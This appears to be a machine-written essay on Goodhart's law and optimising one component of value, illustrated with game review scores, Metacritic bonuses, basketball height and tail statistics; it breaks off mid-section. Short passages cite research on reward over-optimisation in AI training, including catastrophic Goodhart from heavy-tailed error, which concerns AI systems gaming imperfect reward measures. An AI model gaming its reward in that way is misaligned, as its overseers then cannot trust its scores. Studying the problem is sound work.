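# Optimising one component of value: when the other components diverge, and whether a true overall rating exists

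## What it means to optimise one component of value

Most things that people value are good in several respects. A video game, for example, has graphics, gameplay and a story. These qualities usually go together because a studio with money and talent tends to spend both on every part of a game. A player who knows only that the graphics are excellent can therefore reasonably expect the gameplay and story to be better than average. What happens to gameplay and story when someone maximises graphics depends a good deal on how they do it. They might build a game around its graphics, or search thousands of games for the best-looking one. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have all encountered versions of this problem, mostly under the name of Goodhart's law.

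### Components, weightings and proxies

A *component* is one of the separable qualities that determine how good something is. *Overall value* is how good the thing is with every component taken into account, whether or not one number can express it. Expressing it as one number requires a *weighting*, a rule for how much each component counts. For example, a teacher who makes the final mark 40 per cent coursework and 60 per cent examination has chosen a weighting.

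A *proxy* is the quantity that someone optimises in place of overall value. People use proxies because overall value is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of people who care about health but count steps, and people who care about good research but count citations. The simplest kind of proxy, such as a ranking of games by graphics alone, leaves out components. A proxy can also include every component but weight them wrongly, for instance by giving two scores equal weight because nobody knows how much more one of them matters. Some proxies are not components of value, as when a diner picks the restaurant with the longest queue but doesn't value the queue itself.

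### Picking the best and changing the thing

Two components *correlate* when things that score high on one tend to score high on the other. A correlation describes a collection of things as it stands. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* points out that this does not show whether raising one component will keep improving the other.

Suppose that marks in mathematics and French correlate across a school, because pupils with good teachers and quiet homes do better at both. The head needs someone for a mathematics contest and picks the pupil with the top mathematics mark. This is *selection*, which means optimising by choosing the highest scorer from things that already exist, so nobody's marks change. That pupil is probably good at French too, but probably not the best in the school. This is *weak divergence*, in which the other components improve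 less than the optimised one, so the best on one is not the best on another.

Suppose a single pupil at the same school wants the highest possible mathematics mark and spends all their French homework time on mathematics instead. This is *reallocation*, which means optimising by changing the thing itself, moving limited resources towards whatever raises the score. The pupil's French mark drops. This is *strong divergence*, in which the other components get worse as the optimised one improves. The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a related distinction, arguing that the word "optimiser" covers two clusters of process that deserve separate names.

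The school's correlation was positive throughout, but it did not predict what would happen to the pupil's French. The same problem arises in biology. Evolutionary theory predicts that animals must trade reproduction against longevity, since both draw on limited resources, yet studies that compare individuals often find little or no sign of the trade-off. A likely reason, according to *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024), is that individuals differ in how much they have acquired as well as in how they divide it. A well-fed animal can put more into both. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* (2020), a review of insect migration, applies this to flight and egg production, which compete for the same nutrients. Across a population, the two correlate negatively if insects vary more in how they split the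 nutrients than in how much they gather, and positively if they vary more in how much they gather, even though every insect still faces the same trade-off.

Selection can bring strong divergence, and reallocation can avoid it. Someone who searches for the largest flat at a fixed rent is only selecting, but will probably end up with one that is far from the centre or has a bad kitchen. Landlords charge for space, location and condition, so flats at the same rent that have more of one tend to have less of the others. A pupil who has been wasting whole evenings can reallocate some of them to mathematics without getting worse at French.

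The *frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier, covers both exceptions. It is the set of options from which nobody can raise one component without lowering another. From an option behind the frontier, it is possible to raise at least one component without lowering any other.

Neth's toy example shows how maximising one component of value can first raise overall value and then lower it. A society cares about happiness and beauty, and overall value is the sum of the two. Resources are limited, and each further unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the society starts with 3 units of each, a total of 6, and maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. It can use its spare resources to raise happiness to nearly 3.6 while beauty stays at 3, which brings the total close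 to its maximum. The society is then at the frontier, where each further gain in happiness reduces beauty. If it keeps maximising happiness, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a total well below the 6 it started with.

However, if the society starts with only 2 units of each, the same lopsided end state is slightly better than the original total of 4. So strong divergence between components does not always mean that overall value has fallen. That also depends on how good things were at the start and how much the neglected components count.

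### Lagging, staying average and collapsing

The other components can "diverge" in at least three ways. They might keep rising, but more slowly than the optimised one. They might stay about average, in which case optimising does nothing for them. Or they might collapse. It usually makes sense to continue in the first case, but in the third it may be better to stop early, so knowing only that the components diverge is little help in deciding whether to continue.

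*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when selection leads to which outcome. In its model, the measure equals the true goal plus a discrepancy, and optimising means keeping a smaller and smaller share of the top scorers on the measure. In one case, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, in which larger errors become steadily rarer. Stricter selection improves the goal for a while and then stops improving it, although the measure keeps rising. This happens because once the cutoff exceeds the highest possible goal score, raising it further only requires a larger error. The goal levels off close to 1 if the measure is accurate, but barely above one half, the average for a random pick, if the measure is very noisy.

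The effect of selecting on a measure depends a good deal on the *tail* of each distribution, where the very high or very low scores lie. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of personal fortunes, extreme values are far more common than in the normal distribution, or bell curve. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when both the goal and the discrepancy follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, harder selection keeps improving the goal without limit, even though the correlation between measure and goal approaches zero within the shrinking group selected. They call this outcome benign, and it shows that a vanished correlation is not proof of harm.

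They also construct a case that ends badly. Here the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal. An enormous score on the measure is then almost certainly the work of an enormous discrepancy, and the goal sinks towards its minimum as the bar goes up. The example is artificial, but it shows that selection can produce a collapse without anyone altering the things on offer. (Both papers use "weak" and "strong" for over-optimisation that is useless or harmful to the goal as a whole, so their labels do not line up with weak and strong divergence between components.)

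A high correlation between a measure and a goal offers less protection than most people would guess. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for cases where the discrepancies between the two have thick tails. Under this rule, even with a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The danger is much milder when the errors follow a bell curve, but it is often hard to know in practice which kind of error a measure has.

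### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies came out of British monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. It seemed to be, because the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, because it suggested that interest rates alone could keep the growth of money in check. The controls were lifted in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad measure of money grew much faster than the relationship predicted.

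Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart, as he recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997), blamed the change of rules, which had set the banks competing for deposits. They offered such high interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, continued to behave normally. Goodhart noticed that the relationship also broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, almost always most severely for whichever measure the central bank preferred.

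Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to the law. In its original form, the law holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first, as Manheim (2020) acknowledges in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, and Campbell's version puts more stress on the people who learn to exploit a measure.

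The law names a result and leaves the cause open. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four causes, two of them statistical and two that need someone to act. The statistical pair can arise from selection alone:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, such as luck in an examination, so the winner is usually less good than the score suggests.
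- **Extremal:** very high scores lie in a region where the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.

The remaining pair depend on what people do:

- **Causal:** the person using the proxy intervenes in the world and the intervention itself breaks the link, as when someone relies on a wind-speed model to site so many windmills that they slow the wind.
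- **Adversarial:** somebody else, with different aims, takes advantage of the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

Several of these can operate together. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as the most basic because it affects every inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of the scheme, objects that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about regressional effects, and that any definition wide enough to include them is very wide. The history supports this objection. On Goodhart's account, the monetary relationship failed because banks and borrowers changed their behaviour, so it belongs with the variants in which someone acts. The wide definition is still more useful for understanding what happens to neglected components, because a component can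 fall behind whether or not anybody has responded to the measure.

All four variants presuppose a goal for the proxy to depart from. Manheim points out that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed such a goal exists, and that there may not be one. A committee whose members hold incompatible aims may have no coherent goal, in which case there is nothing for a measure to track. Schools are supposed to prepare pupils for work, make them curious, turn them into informed citizens and help them towards satisfying lives, and nobody has settled how much each aim counts.

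A proxy can fail even when what it stands for has no exact score. Neth shows that one version of the argument against maximising a proxy requires only an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, which may leave some pairs unranked. But it is not obvious that games can be ordered by overall quality even in this partial way. Two players can agree on the graphics, gameplay and story of every game and still disagree about which game is best, because one plays for the story and the other skips it. If neither is mistaken, it is unclear what a ranking by graphics is a proxy for.

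## Rating video games by graphics, gameplay and story

Two players who weight graphics, gameplay and story differently can disagree more about the best game in some catalogues than in others. The invented catalogue below has seven games, each marked out of ten on those three components.

| Game | Graphics | Gameplay | Story | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7.7 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 7.3 |
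| C | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7.7 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| G | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

### Choosing from the catalogue

Any of the four games can come first on the same scores, depending on how the components are weighted. A has the best graphics, B the best gameplay and C the best story. D comes second on all three, and with equal weights it is the best game in the catalogue. If a player gives 60 per cent of the weight to graphics and 20 per cent to each of the others, A beats D by 8.6 to 8. Giving 60 per cent to gameplay instead puts B first with 8.4, and giving 60 per cent to story puts C first with 8.6.

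D still rates highest, though, unless someone has a fairly strong preference for one component. If the other two components share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes D only when graphics count for more than about 43 per cent, and the same threshold applies to C and story. B overtakes D only when gameplay counts for more than half, because B's story is weak.

The players' disagreement also has a limit. Each of A, B, C and D scores at least as high as each of E, F and G on every component, so no weighting can rank any of the top four below any of the bottom three, as long as nobody counts a component as a bad thing. The closest any weighting comes is a tie between B and G, for a player who cares only about story. Someone who doesn't know their own weighting can still safely ignore E, F and G.

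Mild selection on graphics is quite a good way to find games that play well, but the strictest selection does no better than picking at random. The average gameplay score is 6.1 across all seven games, 7.75 among the four best-looking, 8 among the best three, 7 among the best two, and 6 for A alone. A's story score of 7 is about a point above average. This is weak divergence, because A's graphics are nearly four points above average and neither of its other scores is as exceptional. In a large population, how far the other components lag depends on how strongly they correlate with the selected one.

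### Why the best games seem to trade graphics for gameplay

Graphics and gameplay have a correlation of about 0.60 across the seven games, but about −0.49 among the top four. The correlations for the other pairs also turn negative, falling from 0.62 to −0.33 for graphics and story, and from 0.52 to −0.61 for gameplay and story.

Most of the positive correlation comes from the gap between good games and bad ones. The top four average 7.75 for both graphics and gameplay, while the bottom three average 4 for both. Removing the bad games removes this gap. The remaining games all have totals between 22 and 24, so a game with extra points for graphics has to have fewer points elsewhere. A game with both poor graphics and poor gameplay would rarely have made the shortlist.

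Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. Two unrelated diseases can seem linked among patients because either one can put a person in hospital. A patient without the first disease was probably admitted for some other reason, which may be the second disease.

A player who only buys acclaimed games sees something like the top four, where better graphics tend to go with worse gameplay. That pattern could come entirely from which games the player looks at, so it doesn't show that developers sacrifice gameplay for graphics. The positive correlation across the whole catalogue doesn't show what happens inside a studio either.

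### Building a game on a fixed budget

An imaginary studio has 108 units to spend on a single game. Each component costs the square of its score, so raising graphics from 2 to 3 costs 5 units and raising them from 9 to 10 costs 19. No component can score below 2. If the studio spends evenly, each component gets 36 units and scores 6. If it maximises graphics, it spends 4 units each on gameplay and story, which score 2, and the other 100 on graphics, which score 10.

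| Graphics | Gameplay and story, each | Total of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 17.4 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 14.0 |

The first extra point of graphics lowers gameplay and story by a little under 0.6 points each, and the last lowers them by about 1.7 each. This is strong divergence, very different from the catalogue, where someone who picked A for its looks also got a 10 for graphics, but with a 6 for gameplay and a 7 for story. The studio's version has worse gameplay than F, the worst game in the catalogue.

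The two examples are consistent if studios have different budgets. Under the studio's cost rule, A would have cost 185 units and F 22. Games in the catalogue with good graphics tend to have good gameplay too because some studios could afford both, just as well-fed animals can put more into both reproduction and survival. A studio with 108 units to spend can't get A's gameplay by copying A's graphics.

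Whether the maximised game is worse depends on how much weight the player gives graphics. A player who gives graphics 60 per cent of the weight rates it 6.8 and the balanced game 6. This player would still prefer the studio to stop a bit earlier, at about 9.4 for graphics and 3.1 each for gameplay and story, which they would rate 6.9. Only players who give graphics more than about 71 per cent of the weight would want the studio to maximise graphics.

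### How reviewers and researchers combine scores

Hartup (2014) recalls in *Criticism vs reviews* that game reviewers used to mark a game's graphics, sound and "playability" separately and then average the marks. Later reviews kept the overall score but based it on looser criteria. Readers can check the weighting in an average of sub-scores and disagree with it, whereas they have to guess whatever weighting is behind a looser score.

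In *What drives a review score?*, Bernbeck and his team at the games research company EEDAR tried to work out from the text of reviews what influences a game's score. They sorted reviewers' praise and complaints into eight categories, then estimated each category's influence from how much reviewers wrote about it and how strongly they felt. Comparisons with rival games and earlier games in the same series had twice the influence of general remarks about gameplay. Plot also mattered a lot. Multiplayer features were the third most discussed subject but had little influence, probably because most reviewers play before release, when nobody else is online. These are estimates of what reviewers cared about, and nobody tested them by changing a game and having it reviewed again. They also varied by genre and even by series, so there may be no single weighting to find.

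Reviewers in the same analysis, which includes games from 2014, mostly praised graphics and criticised narrative. Bernbeck took this as a sign of diminishing returns to better graphics and suggested that developers put more effort into other things. The invented studio should do the same if it has already reached 9 for graphics and wants a higher total.

Researchers have a more systematic version of the old sub-scores. The Game User Experience Satisfaction Scale, or GUESS, is a questionnaire that grew out of a study of more than 1,300 players and about 450 games. Its developers explained in The Conversation that it covers nine factors:

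- how easy the game is to learn and use
- its story
- how absorbing it is
- how much fun it is
- how much creative freedom it allows
- its sound
- its visuals
- how strongly it motivates people to keep playing
- how well it connects players with each other

The full questionnaire has 55 questions. Keebler, Shelstad and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the GUESS-18*, cut it to 18, two for each factor. In both versions, researchers average the answers within each factor and then add up the nine averages, so every factor counts equally. The long version has eleven questions on usability and three on visuals, so adding up all the answers directly would make usability count nearly four times as much as visuals.

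Equal weighting is still a choice, and sometimes an awkward one. In *Validation of the Game User Experience Satisfaction Scale (GUESS-18)*, Freitas, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave a Portuguese version of the scale to 259 Brazilian secondary school students, and 35 of them marked the social questions "not applicable" because their game had no multiplayer mode. It isn't clear that a single-player game should lose points for that. It's also a little odd to count fun as one factor among nine, since many players would say that fun is the whole point and that good sound and visuals matter because they add to it.

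The developers of GUESS advise shoppers to look for high scores on the factors they care about, and don't treat the total score as decisive. They describe a shooter that scores higher on usability, visuals and sound, and an online role-playing game that scores higher on story, creative freedom and social connection.

The scale also gives a rough idea of how strongly the components of real games are correlated. Keebler and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.785 for all 18 questions. This statistic increases with the correlations between answers, but also with the number of questions. If all the questions vary by about the same amount, an alpha of 0.785 implies an average correlation of only about 0.17 between pairs of questions.

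The correlation of 0.17 is a very rough guide to the correlation across all published games, which could well be higher because of Berkson's paradox. Participants rated a game of their own choice that they had played for at least ten hours in the past three months, and few people spend ten hours on a game that is bad in every way. When Freitas and colleagues had their students pick a game they played often, the scores bunched towards the top of the scale, which the researchers attributed partly to this choice. On the other hand, players who love a game may rate everything about it generously, which would raise the measured correlation.

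Critics and players may also use different weightings. In *An exploratory study of the relationship between meaning-making and quality in games*, Fabricatore, Gyaurov and Lopez (2019) asked experienced players how well 14 games helped them understand what was going on and why it mattered. Games that did this well tended to have better ratings from critics, but not from players. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive.

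Measures of a whole game can disagree too. Tim Cain, co-creator of *Fallout*, compared his own games in a video that Turbo Wiki's *What Makes A Good Game* summarises. *The Outer Worlds* sold the most copies, and *Arcanum* takes the longest to play. *Fallout* is the most popular and ties with *Pillars of Eternity* for the best reviews. For originality, Cain could argue for either *Arcanum* or *Fallout*. No game wins on every measure, but the summary's claim that each measure has a different winner is a bit too strong, since *Fallout* comes up three times. Cain concludes that a good game is simply one that you like, which would mean that no weighting is correct for everybody.

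### Metacritic scores as bonus targets

Game publishers have often needed a single number anyway, and many have used Metacritic's. The website, launched in 2001, converts critics' scores to a 100-point scale and averages them into a "Metascore". It gives some publications more weight than others and keeps the weights secret. Co-founder Marc Doyle told Kotaku, for a 2013 investigation, that removing the weights wouldn't have a huge effect.

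The conversion to a common scale may be a bigger problem. The critic Tom Chick gives three stars out of five to games he likes, while the magazine *Game Informer* gives 6 out of 10 to games of "limited appeal", and Metacritic converts both scores to 60. A few low scores can also lower an average considerably. Feargus Urquhart, the head of the studio Obsidian, pointed out that adding a single 35 to ten scores of 90 lowers the average to 85.

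Metacritic and its rival OpenCritic both average critics' scores, but their results for the same game can differ noticeably. Shortly before its release, Obsidian's *The Outer Worlds 2* had 85 on Metacritic and 79 on OpenCritic, according to Foster's *The Outer Worlds 2 Just Edges Past Fallout* (2025). *Phantom Blade Zero* scored higher on OpenCritic, with 91 compared with 88 on Metacritic, according to GamesRadar+'s *Phantom Blade Zero's Metacritic score beats out Onimusha and Nioh 3* (2026). It ranked joint second for the year on OpenCritic and 21st on Metacritic, partly because Metacritic's list included re-releases and add-ons.

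Publishers had a reason to care about Metascores. In *On the Validity of Metacritic in Assessing Game Value*, Greenwood-Ericksen, Poorman and Papp compared scores and sales for 196 console games and found a correlation of 0.55. Sales climbed much faster once scores passed about 80, and the correlation rose to 0.72 when they used logarithms to allow for this curve. This suggests that the score tracked something publishers wanted, though it doesn't show that higher scores cause higher sales, because a good game can please critics and buyers separately.

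According to the designer Kim Swift, it was "pretty common" by 2013 for contracts to include bonuses that depended on the Metascore. A former employee of a major publisher told Kotaku that these bonuses limited the publisher's risk. If a developer wanted $1.2 million and the publisher would only pay $1 million, the publisher could offer the difference as a bonus for a good score. Another former employee thought the real purpose was to avoid paying royalties, but nobody gave Kotaku hard evidence of that.

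Some of the targets were nearly impossible to meet. Urquhart recalled a publisher who would pay a royalty only if the game scored 95. He replied that six games had reached that score in five years, all with at least three times the budget the publisher was offering. In the example of the invented studio, this would be a game well beyond the frontier.

The targets seem to have changed some games. The designer Matt Burns recalled that producers worked out what reviewers noticed, such as detailed graphics and online multiplayer, and put in as much of it as they could, sometimes adding multiplayer modes late in development. If Bernbeck's later estimates also apply to those years, the multiplayer modes may not have raised scores much. The studio Creative Assembly estimated how much individual features would add to the Metascore, in steps as small as half a per cent. But Swift said she had never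 seen a developer change part of a game purely to raise its score.

Others targeted the reviewers. One senior developer told Kotaku that he had paid a critic known for erratic scores to write a private mock review, then shredded it without reading it. Because the critic had taken the studio's money, they could no longer review the game in public. This is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart, since the score could go up without any change to the game.

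The best-known case of a bonus tied to review scores involves *Fallout: New Vegas*, a role-playing game that Obsidian made for the publisher Bethesda in 2010. In 2012 the Obsidian co-founder Chris Avellone wrote on Twitter that the studio had received a flat payment with no royalties, plus a bonus if the game reached 85 on Metacritic. GameSpot's *Obsidian denied bonus over New Vegas Metacritic score* quotes the post and notes that Bethesda declined to comment. The game got 84 on PC and Xbox 360, and 82 on PlayStation 3. An unnamed source told Kotaku that the bonus was worth $1 million, or about $14,000 for each member of the team, but nothing else in these accounts supports that figure.

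Avellone himself rejects the usual version of the story, in which Bethesda cheated Obsidian. His answer to that question is "Nope", in a later post that appears in GameBanshee's *Fallout Apocrypha*. Bethesda had offered the bonus on top of the contract, without Obsidian asking for it. 80 Level's *Chris Avellone on Bethesda, Obsidian, Fallout 3 & New Vegas 2* reports that he also said the money would not have prevented the layoffs at the studio around that time.

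Kotaku used the case to argue that the whole system was broken. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *How Metacritic scores manipulate game development* replied that the system had worked, because a bonus for quality shouldn't pay out on a game with serious bugs. Reviewers did mark the game down for its bugs, and *The Escapist*'s reviewer, who gave it 80, said so explicitly.

Avellone's more recent comments mostly support the commenter. In an interview covered by FRVR's *Fallout New Vegas' Chris Avellone says Bethesda's engine wasn't to blame*, he said Obsidian had "dropped the ball" on technical performance. The team had to rebuild the city of Vegas about three times, and it never pushed for help from Bethesda's level designers, who knew how to avoid the problem. If he is right, Obsidian was some way behind the frontier and could have made the game run better without giving up any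 of its story. His account needs some caution, since PC Gamer notes that he left Obsidian on bad terms with its management in 2015.

This famous case is better evidence of how much can depend on the way reviewers weight a game's qualities than it is of Goodhart's law. None of these accounts describes Obsidian distorting the game to please reviewers, or the bonus making the score less accurate. PC Gamer's *'It took about 5 years' for people to start liking Fallout* reports that the game's director, Josh Sawyer, has said it was buggy and not especially well received at launch, and that players took about five years to like it. Many now consider it the best of the modern *Fallout* games, largely for its story and the freedom it gives players. A critic who cared a little more about those things in 2010, and a little less about crashes, could reasonably have given it a higher score.

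The forum commenter also sensibly suggested that contracts pay a bonus that rises gradually with the score. A studio that got 84 would then receive slightly less than one that got 85, instead of losing the whole bonus. But the amount would still depend on how critics happened to weigh bugs against story in the week the game came out.

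## Height and basketball: choosing from a population by one trait

In the catalogue of seven games, the one with the best graphics had only a slightly better story than average. In larger populations, too, the other trait lags behind the one used for selection, and the size of this gap can often be calculated.

The average player in the NBA, the top American basketball league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Height helps, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the league. Gregory Lewis collected several similar cases in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an essay on LessWrong. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best players of their time, and the richest people tend to be very clever but not the cleverest.

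### Why the best on one trait is rarely the best on another

Taking one trait to an extreme might make others worse. A very tall player might be less agile, for example, and a tennis player who works too much on serving might neglect the rest of the game. Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs like these are common, but he thinks it would be odd if there were one every time, and his own explanation doesn't depend on them.

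A plot of two correlated traits, with one dot per person, usually forms a rough ellipse. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but its ends are still rounded, so the dot furthest to the right usually isn't the highest. When the correlation is very strong, it takes a large population to fill in the rounded end, and in a small population the same person may well rank highest on both traits.

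Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, weighted equally. The two traits are independent, and each follows a bell curve. Scores are in standard deviations from the average. On a given trait, about one person in 44 scores above +2, and about one in 30,000 above +4.

Suppose 10 people score +4 for intelligence. There should be around 500 people at +3. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, so the more intelligent group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of 10 people will typically score about +1.5, and the most conscientious of 500 about +3. The best combined score is therefore about 5.5 in the small group and 6 in the large one. The richest person probably comes from the larger group, because it has more chances to include someone who is also exceptionally conscientious.

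The tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best basketball player, because there are so few extremely tall people that probably none of them is also among the most agile, the strongest and the best coordinated. Height is still a good basis for a guess, and Lewis would bet on someone who is 6 feet 11 over someone who is 6 feet 4 if he knew nothing else about them.

### Regression to the mean

For two traits that jointly follow a normal distribution, the size of the lag depends only on their correlation, r. With both scores in standard deviations from the average:

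expected second score = r × first score

This works because the second score equals r times the first score plus an independent part that averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Since r is less than 1 unless the traits match perfectly, people who are extreme on one trait are on average less extreme on the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It works in both directions, so the best players are also less exceptional in height than in skill.

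Lewis confuses R-squared with r when he puts numbers on this. He treats R-squared, the share of the variation in one trait that the other accounts for, as the cosine of the angle between the two traits in a geometric picture of the data. He concludes that when R-squared is 0.5, someone at +4 on one trait should average +2 on the other. The cosine is actually r, so a score of +4 predicts +2 when r is 0.5, which makes R-squared 0.25. When R-squared is 0.5, r is about 0.71 and the prediction is about +2.8. The difference matters because only about one person in 400 scores above +2.8. The higher prediction applies to his own toy model, where intelligence accounts for exactly half the variation in wealth.

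The table below uses a correlation of 0.6. In each row, someone picks the person with the highest first score.

| People to choose from | Their first score | Their expected second score | Gap | People who would beat that second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.51 | +1.50 | 1.00 | about 7 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +1.94 | 1.30 | about 26 |
| 1,000,000 | +4.86 | +2.92 | 1.94 | about 1,800 |

Searching a million people instead of a thousand improves both scores, so the larger search is worthwhile even for someone who cares about the second trait. But the gap widens from 1.30 to 1.94, and far more people are better on the second trait than the person chosen. This is weak divergence, and under a normal distribution with positive r it never becomes strong divergence, however large the population.

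The same formula explains the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, also called the *winner's curse*, where the first score is a measurement and the second is the true value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the promising ones, gives an example. Suppose a change makes a system worse by one unit, and the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. The change will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the test overstates its effect by about 1.53 units on average.

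### When the tails stay together

The formula gives an average, but not how often the same people are exceptional on both traits. With a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.6, about 39 per cent of the people in the top tenth on one trait are also in the top tenth on the other. The overlap is 19 per cent for the top hundredth, 9 per cent for the top thousandth and 1.4 per cent for the top millionth. For any correlation below 1, the overlap shrinks towards zero as the cutoff gets stricter. But 1.4 per cent is still far more than the one in a million that would overlap if the traits were unrelated.

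Some other distributions have *tail dependence*, which means that the overlap levels off above zero as the top fraction shrinks. One way to produce it is to multiply both scores in each pair of correlated normal scores by the same random factor, which is occasionally enormous. In one standard version, the bivariate Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a correlation of 0.6 gives an overlap that never falls below about 37 per cent. The expected second score is still 0.6 times the first, but the second score varies more widely around this average when the first is extreme, so it has a reasonable chance of being extreme too.

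Two heavy-tailed traits have tail dependence only if something affects both, as the 2008 financial crisis did when assets that normally moved separately fell together. If the traits are unrelated, a huge value of one doesn't help predict the other.

*Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, applies this to human careers. Its main example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. If about 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people belong to the elite of some field, and success in each field is independent, the expected number of people in the elite of two fields is about one, and in the elite of four about one in a hundred billion. By the post's count, around 50 people have reached the elite of two fields and four or five have reached the elite of four, including Benjamin Franklin and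 Leonardo da Vinci.

According to the post, Schwarzenegger succeeded in several fields because success in one field makes success in the next more likely. A documentary about bodybuilding made him famous, his fame and physique got him film roles, and his film career helped him become governor. A general trait such as drive seems too weak to explain this, since conscientiousness correlates with job performance at only about 0.19. The post therefore distinguishes between settings where traits share only weak causes, so the people highest on one are usually not the highest on another, and settings where one success leads to another, so the same people tend to be at the top of both. It leaves open which kind of setting AI training is.

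The distinction is sound, but people who are elite in two fields are weak evidence for it. Suppose two fields each have an elite of 50,000, and abilities in them are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. Even without tail dependence, about 40 people should be in both elites, compared with fewer than one if the abilities were uncorrelated. People who are elite in four fields are much harder to explain this way, but there are only a handful of them, and the post picks both the people and the fields after the fact.

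Different people can still come top in different traits when those traits are tail dependent. Schwarzenegger was arguably the best bodybuilder of his time, but he wasn't the best actor or the richest property investor. Even with an overlap of 37 per cent, most people at the very top on one trait are not at the very top on the other.

### When the measure is value plus error

Selection means keeping only the items whose measured score is above a threshold, t, and harder selection means raising t. Harder selection always helps when the distribution is normal, but it can stop helping when the distribution has a different shape. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explained why in a 2023 post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gave proofs. They were interested in AI systems that learn from imperfect reward scores, but the theorems apply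 to any measure that equals value plus an independent error.

"Error" here means everything in the measure that isn't value. For example, if someone uses wealth to find intelligent people, luck is part of the error.

**Light-tailed error.** The average value of the selected items rises without limit if two conditions hold:

- Value has a finite average and no upper bound.
- As t grows, an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above t.

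Normally distributed errors meet the second condition. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 5 is about 290 times as common as an error above 6.

To see why the theorem holds, we can compare items with a value below some level, c, to items with a value above c + 1. To pass the bar, t, an item in the lower group needs an error of more than t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is always enough for an item in the higher group. As the bar rises, the larger error becomes so much rarer than the smaller one that almost none of the selected items come from the lower group. This is true for every c, so the average value of the selected items eventually exceeds any level.

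**Heavy-tailed error.** The average value of the selected items returns to the average of the whole population if three conditions hold:

- Value has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- Value has a much lighter tail than the error. Formally, for some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(value > t) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

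In the proof, an item of value v passes the bar t with probability P(error > t − v). When the error has a heavy tail, this probability hardly depends on v. For example, if the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³, an error above 99 is only 3 per cent more likely than an error above 100, so an extra unit of value barely raises an item's chance of passing. Selection therefore leaves the mix of values almost the same as in the population. An item could also pass because its value and error are both fairly large, or because its value alone is enormous, but the second and third conditions make these cases too rare to affect the average.

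If value has the heavier tail, an extreme score is instead due almost entirely to value. But if luck has a much heavier tail than intelligence, the very richest people will be about as intelligent as anyone else, while people who are only fairly rich may well be cleverer than average.

Kwa and colleagues also ran simulations in which they drew N items at random and kept the one with the best score, for values of N up to 65,536. With normal error, the value of the chosen item kept rising as N grew. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed errors, value rose at first, then started to fall when N was between about 100 and 1,000. It fell even though value had twice the standard deviation of the error, which gave the measure and value a correlation of about 0.89 across the whole population.

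The fall counts as strong divergence, but as long as the error is independent of value, the selected items are on average at least as good as a random pick.

### Limited value and uneven errors

Value often has a maximum. An answer to a sum can't be better than correct, for instance. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what happens in this case, again assuming independent errors:

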